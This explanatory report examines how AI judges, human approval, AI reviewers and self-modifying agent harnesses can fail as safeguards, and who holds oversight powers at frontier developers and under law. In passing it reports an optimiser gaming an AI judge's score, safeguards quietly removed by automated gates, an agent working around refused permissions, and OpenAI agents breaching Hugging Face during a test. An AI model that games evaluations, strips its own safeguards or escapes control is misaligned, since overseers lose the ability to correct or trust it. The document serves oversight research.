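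Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a company's systems in which one AI model rewrote instructions and another from the same model family scored the results. In an early prototype, an AI judge rated software quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and an optimiser was used to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the judge's marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

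The reference answers had a similar weakness. To enlarge the software test, Wahi's team adjusted a model to match human scores on 15 of the test's 54 items, then used it to label the other 39. Wahi admits this put a model in the position the paper argues against, but says the alternative was to have no test.

Wahi now splits the work among several agents, none of which can both propose and apply a change. An AI judge still reviews each proposal, because mechanical checks cannot tell whether a new rule is general or merely memorises a test case. But the judge cannot overrule a mechanical check that rejects a proposal.

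### Human approval at machine speed

Having people approve what the agents do is the obvious safeguard, but people can receive so many requests that they click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this "approval fatigue". A coding agent can make hundreds of requests in one session. Reviewing 300 requests at a minute each would take five hours, which is probably longer than the user expected to spend on the whole task.

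A high acceptance rate for permission requests, like the one Anthropic has reported, doesn't prove that people are approving carelessly, because most requests may be harmless. A developer could test this by planting harmful requests and counting how often people refuse them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval and 31 involved an approval request that gave too little information to judge; some reports involved both. The requests typically showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the collection contains only cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how often approval prevented damage.

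*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set.

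*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports, from usage data, that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting may work well for code that a user can easily restore. It suits the replacement of E less well, because E2 might accept a harmful change before anyone steps in.

Huang and Zhou suggest that software should block clearly dangerous actions, allow clearly safe ones and leave the rest to people. This reduces the number of requests people must review, but if the sorting rules classify an edit to E as routine, nobody will see it.

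### When AI writes most of the code

The best evidence on human review at scale comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. They roughly reached the target ten months later, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

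The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

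The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the pattern suggests that reviewers handled the extra demand mainly by giving less attention to each change.

The study found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed low, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects, serious incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company did not randomly assign changes to AI, so people may have given it the safer ones. The company had also paid for unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so its results may not be typical.

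Companies and projects may differ in how they review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. Both findings can be true, because people may examine some changes more closely and let others through.

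### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look at every change, including those that busy people would skip. In He and colleagues' study, AI review eventually covered more pull requests than human review had at any point in the period reported. Few human approvers would agree to be tested on thousands of planted faults, but a developer can test an AI reviewer this way before relying on it, and can test several together to see which faults they all miss.

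*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tests AI reviewers on 300 invented company projects, such as buying software or connecting two systems. Each project went through several gates, including legal, security and architecture reviews. To pass a gate, a model had to reach the right decision, identify the problems and necessary actions, cite evidence and stay within its authority. Three models completed 899 usable runs in total.

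| Model | Gates passed | Projects with every gate right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% |

The second column of percentages is much lower because small error rates add up across gates. The projects averaged between five and six gates, and a model that passes each gate with probability 0.95 passes all of them only about 75 percent of the time. A developer that relies on a chain of AI reviews should therefore look at the result for the whole chain.

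An ordinary program passed all 1,700 gates, so these decisions did not need a language model once Canale had supplied the rules and facts in a structured form. AI reviewers would be more useful where the evidence is in untidy documents, but the experiment did not compare the two on such material. It also had no human reviewers, so it cannot show whether the models did better or worse than people.

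Canale also explains why automation may not save work. Suppose people spend 100 hours on 100 reviews, and 50 of those hours go to 20 difficult ones. If software takes over the other 80 but people spend 40 minutes checking each of them, the total rises to about 103 hours.

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they are not always consistent. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the AI judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of comparisons when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. Jing found that a model often gave different verdicts on identical cases. Fixed checks are more dependable wherever a rule can be written down, so AI review is most useful for questions that those checks cannot answer and people would not have time to review.

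### How a gate loses its spare safeguards

A gate can weaken a system gradually even if every change it accepts looks safe. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the instructions, notes and tool rules around a fixed model. A gate tests each new version on a batch of tasks and keeps it if it scores better. When two safeguards prevent the same harm, removing one has almost no visible effect because the other still works. The gate's decision then depends only on task success, and it may accept the removal.

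So and colleagues measure what is lost as a margin, the smallest number of safeguards that would have to be removed before the rate of harm exceeds 5 percent. In one of their two test settings, an agent might log in with another user's credentials by mistake. Four written safeguards were meant to prevent this. With the main model, either of two of them was enough on its own, so the margin was 2. Removing one of those two lowered the margin to 1 but caused almost no new harm. If the rate of new harm is at most 5 percent, a gate that checks four relevant tasks has at most a 19 percent chance of detecting any (1 − 0.95⁴).

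The researchers ran 411 series of changes under ten kinds of gate. In the credentials setting, a gate that accepted any improvement in the score left the agent unprotected in five of six series, while one that required a statistically significant improvement left it unprotected in none.

Significance tests were less useful where a safeguard made the agent slower or less successful, because removing it then brought a real improvement. Larger tests measured success more precisely and so were better at detecting that improvement, but they did not measure the margin. In the other setting, where an agent cleaned up computer files, one safeguard reduced success by 15 percentage points. The strict gate kept the agent protected in all six series when each test had 20 tasks, but in none when each had 40.

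The lost margin can matter when somebody changes the model. One gate checked for harm on every relevant task in its batch and still accepted three deletions. The final harness caused harm in 2.5 percent of runs with the original model, but in 57.5 percent with a weaker one. With two stronger models, the rate was at most 5 percent. So and colleagues did not study how often operators switch models without retesting.

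In 393 of the 411 series, the researchers chose the deletions, so the results show which deletions gates let through but not how often agents propose them. In the other 18, a model rewrote the text freely. It rarely removed a whole safeguard but often relaxed the checks inside one.

Two remedies preserved the margin. A gate can refuse any edit to the safety text, or it can remove each safeguard in turn and accept a new version only if it stays safe every time. The developer could use the second method to test E2. If E has two separate checks for missing logs and E2 has only one, both evaluators will catch every such fault in the reference set, and the case-by-case comparison will show no difference. Switching off one check at a time would reveal that E2 has no backup check for missing logs.

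## Who holds these powers at AI developers and under current law?

An evaluator of an AI system depends on whoever can appoint, pay, dismiss or overrule them, or change the rules they work under. If one executive holds all five powers, the evaluator can advise that executive but cannot stop them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release, and those rules leave most of the five powers inside the company.

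### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached either level and whether its safeguards are adequate.

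The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and names its chair. The group makes recommendations on releases and on proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive or delegate makes the final decision on both, and can decide on a release without the group. At the developer in the example, these powers would let the chief executive install E2 against the advice of every approver and rewrite the rule for replacing E.

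The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This power matters because a model outside the framework never goes through the later steps.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI makes all these judgements itself.

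OpenAI's board is the main check on its chief executive, whose decisions the board may reverse. The board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), oversees major releases. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to this on two conditions: the committee must stay within the Foundation, and it must be able to halt a release. Unlike company policies, these are conditions OpenAI cannot drop on its own. But when the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to control.

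In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document because models were "approaching or reaching" that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had concluded that its Astra model might already be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test.

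OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had both judged the model's ability and chosen its safeguards, so one misjudgement affected both. It has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing.

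### How OpenAI's directors lost their seats

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been consistently candid with the board. The directors had the legal power to do this. They answered to no shareholders and chose their own successors.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed with two new members.

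The new directors hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI added that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and made it hard to oversee the company.

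The outgoing directors formally approved their own replacements, as E would if its approval were enough to install E2, but they had little choice once most of the staff had threatened to leave. No rule gave employees or Microsoft a vote on who sat on the board, so this weakness would not have appeared in a list of formal powers.

### Anthropic's trustees and its pause pledge

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under it. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to give people with no financial stake in the company some control over it.

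The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until the Trust could elect a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, as the trustees of many charities do.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This gives the company a remedy if the trustees act badly, but it is also a weakness, because the Trust exists partly to resist investors when their interests conflict with the public's.

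In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped a central pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety.

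A company has the strongest reason to withdraw a pledge to pause when pausing is expensive, which is also when the pledge is most useful. Anthropic may be right that it would do little good to pause alone, but no one outside its own governance had to agree to the change in its pledge. A fixed delay before such a change takes effect would at least give outsiders time to object while the old rule still applied.

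### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Google writes the framework and also staffs the internal councils at Google and Google DeepMind that, under the February 2025 version, review the company's response when a model sets off a warning.

Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit. Its parent, Alphabet, has an ordinary board, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of shareholder votes. This arrangement is simpler than its rivals', but anyone who wants to overrule an internal council only has to persuade people inside the same company.

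### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

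Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, began in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

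Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest.

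OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person, four-month investigation into whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and other bad behaviour. Outsiders will therefore assess an evaluator as well as a model, but neither organisation decides whether OpenAI keeps using its tests.

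The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

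Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement still doesn't give them employee-like access.

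The developer also chooses who examines it, much as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes part of the problem, but an evaluator that wants to return next year still has a reason to keep the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot revoke the authority of a supervisor whom the law places there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

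Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges's criticism, and they handle publication better than Gyges might have expected. They don't let METR delay a release or stay on if Anthropic ends the arrangement. METR could still warn the public about a problem, but only if it found the problem while it had access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

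Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. A short project with limited access could satisfy the pledge without giving anyone the access Altman had promised earlier in the same month.

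Unlike an outside auditor, a board committee can order management to stop. But the chief executive may influence who joins the board, and the committee gets most of its information from management. Both the committee and the auditor would be more useful if the auditor reported directly to the committee and only the committee could dismiss the auditor.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

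OpenAI meets this requirement with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also publicly summarizes its compliance with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, seven officers or groups inside the company may propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

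SB 53 therefore makes a developer keep its published promises but lets it change them. The law could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping a pledge to pause, as long as Anthropic published the new version and explained the change. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not give any outsider the final decision.

Other state bills have addressed the assessors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and that certified developers gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Illinois legislators considered outside audits of developers in SB 315. A licence or register can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer free to choose any approved auditor can still look for a lenient one.

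The state can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The allegations have not yet been proven in court.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on independence, but they cover only some AI systems. Certain high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need approval from a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess them. A notified body must be independent of the provider, must not have helped to design or market the system and must not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. The Act also applies separation of duties to the choice of evaluator, by requiring that the people in the national authority who decide whether to authorise a body are not the ones who assessed it.

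Providers choose and pay their notified body, and they can assess most high-risk systems themselves. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Different rules apply to the general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its signatories should normally use independent outside evaluators, but they may go without them in some cases, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

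The European Commission has powers that METR lacks at Anthropic. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2026, but the Commission has to decide to use them and needs people who understand the models.

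| Who judges or oversees | Who appoints them? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss them? | Who can overrule them? | Who can change the rule? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, by not reappointing them | Chief executive or delegate, then the board | Chief executive or delegate, then the board | Company policy |
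| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The board | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Trustees may have no financial stake in Anthropic | Trustees, by not re-electing them | A large supermajority of stockholders, by changing the Trust's powers | Trustees with the board or stockholders, or a large supermajority of stockholders alone | Trust agreement and company charter |
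| Google DeepMind's councils | Google | Google | Google | Google's management | Google | Company policy |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Varies; METR has said it takes no fee | The developer, by ending access | The developer decides how to respond | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Contract |
| EU notified bodies | The provider, from an authorised list | The provider | A national authority can withdraw authorisation | National authorities | EU legislators | Law |
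| The Commission's experts | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, then EU courts | EU legislators | Law |

In the rows based on company policy, the developer holds every power. Embedded evaluators make the judgement independently of the company, but the company still appoints and dismisses them. The last row is the only one in which somebody other than the developer holds all five powers.

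### What directors owe the company

Company law also gives directors some responsibility for these arrangements. OpenAI's business, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware companies. Under Delaware cases beginning with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports major risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Stanford Law School argues that this duty already matters to companies whose AI systems modify themselves.

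For example, a board could be at risk if it knew that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and asked for no controls. The design choices that Stanford Law School identifies as problems include letting models deploy their own code changes without a second approver. In the 2023 *McDonald's* case, a Delaware court held that the duty also applies to officers, who must look for serious problems within their own area and report them upwards. A chief AI officer who learned that a system had begun erasing its logs would probably have to tell the board.

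The duty is hard to enforce. Anyone who sues must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and support the claim with specific facts. The Delaware courts dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to attack its customers, because the complaint lacked specific facts showing bad faith. No court has yet held that the safety of self-improving AI is so central to a company that the board must have its own system for monitoring it.

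Even if a court did, the duty would mainly require directors to set up reporting on such risks. A board that received regular reports on E's replacement could meet that duty and still let E approve E2.

### Can a developer govern itself from within?

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that an AI developer cannot govern itself. In Sawaf's view, governing, like refereeing or issuing licences, requires a judge whose authority does not come from the party being judged. A football team that makes the calls in its own match is not refereeing at all. The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable, so Sawaf regards its framework as internal risk management, however careful it is.

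Sawaf also argues that a system and its judgement of itself tend to fail together, as can happen with reviewers that share one model. Even if an internal evaluator never made a mistake, outsiders could not independently confirm it. Regulation doesn't fully solve the problem, because regulators depend on what companies report.

The argument from the meaning of "governance" is the least persuasive. Renaming internal review would not change how many dangerous models it stops. The argument about shared failure is strong when a model judges itself or a closely related model, but weaker when a separate team tests it. Such a team doesn't share the model's flaws, although it works for the same company as the people who want to release it. Sawaf's point about confirmation is the most persuasive, since a company's assurance gives the public little evidence if nobody else can examine the basis for it.

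Sawaf cites auditors, bank supervisors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as examples of judges who are separate from the companies they oversee. These examples also support leaving much of the work to the companies themselves. Companies still pay their auditors, and drug manufacturers run the trials whose data the FDA examines. The FDA's advantage is that it can demand the data and refuse approval.

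Sawaf instead proposes an outside layer of software between an AI system and its users, which could block harmful requests or actions as they happen. Public authorities would oversee the layer, rather than the developer. This might help with a model in public use, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The layer would have caught that attack only if OpenAI had also been required to route its tests through it. Somebody would also have to appoint the people who ran the layer and approve each new version of it, which raises the problem of E and E2 again.

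Sawaf argues that people outside a company can have the access that serious oversight needs. This contradicts the usual defence of internal governance, that only employees can see enough of the system to judge it. METR's staff can now see much of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, which supports Sawaf's view. But a company can cut back access granted by contract when it most wants to hide something, so the law would have to guarantee that access.

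Expertise is also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Many of the people with this knowledge have worked for a developer or have friends who do, so strict rules on independence could exclude some of the best evaluators. The shortage also creates a common cause of failure. METR now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any fault its methods miss could go unnoticed at both.

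Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, since details of a dangerous capability could help criminals and details of training could help competitors. An outside evaluator can examine such material and publish only its conclusions, which Anthropic says is its aim. Disputes are then about who controls the redactions. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR's right to object in public gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, but readers still cannot see what is missing. A regulator or court with private access to the full report could settle the dispute without publishing the secret.
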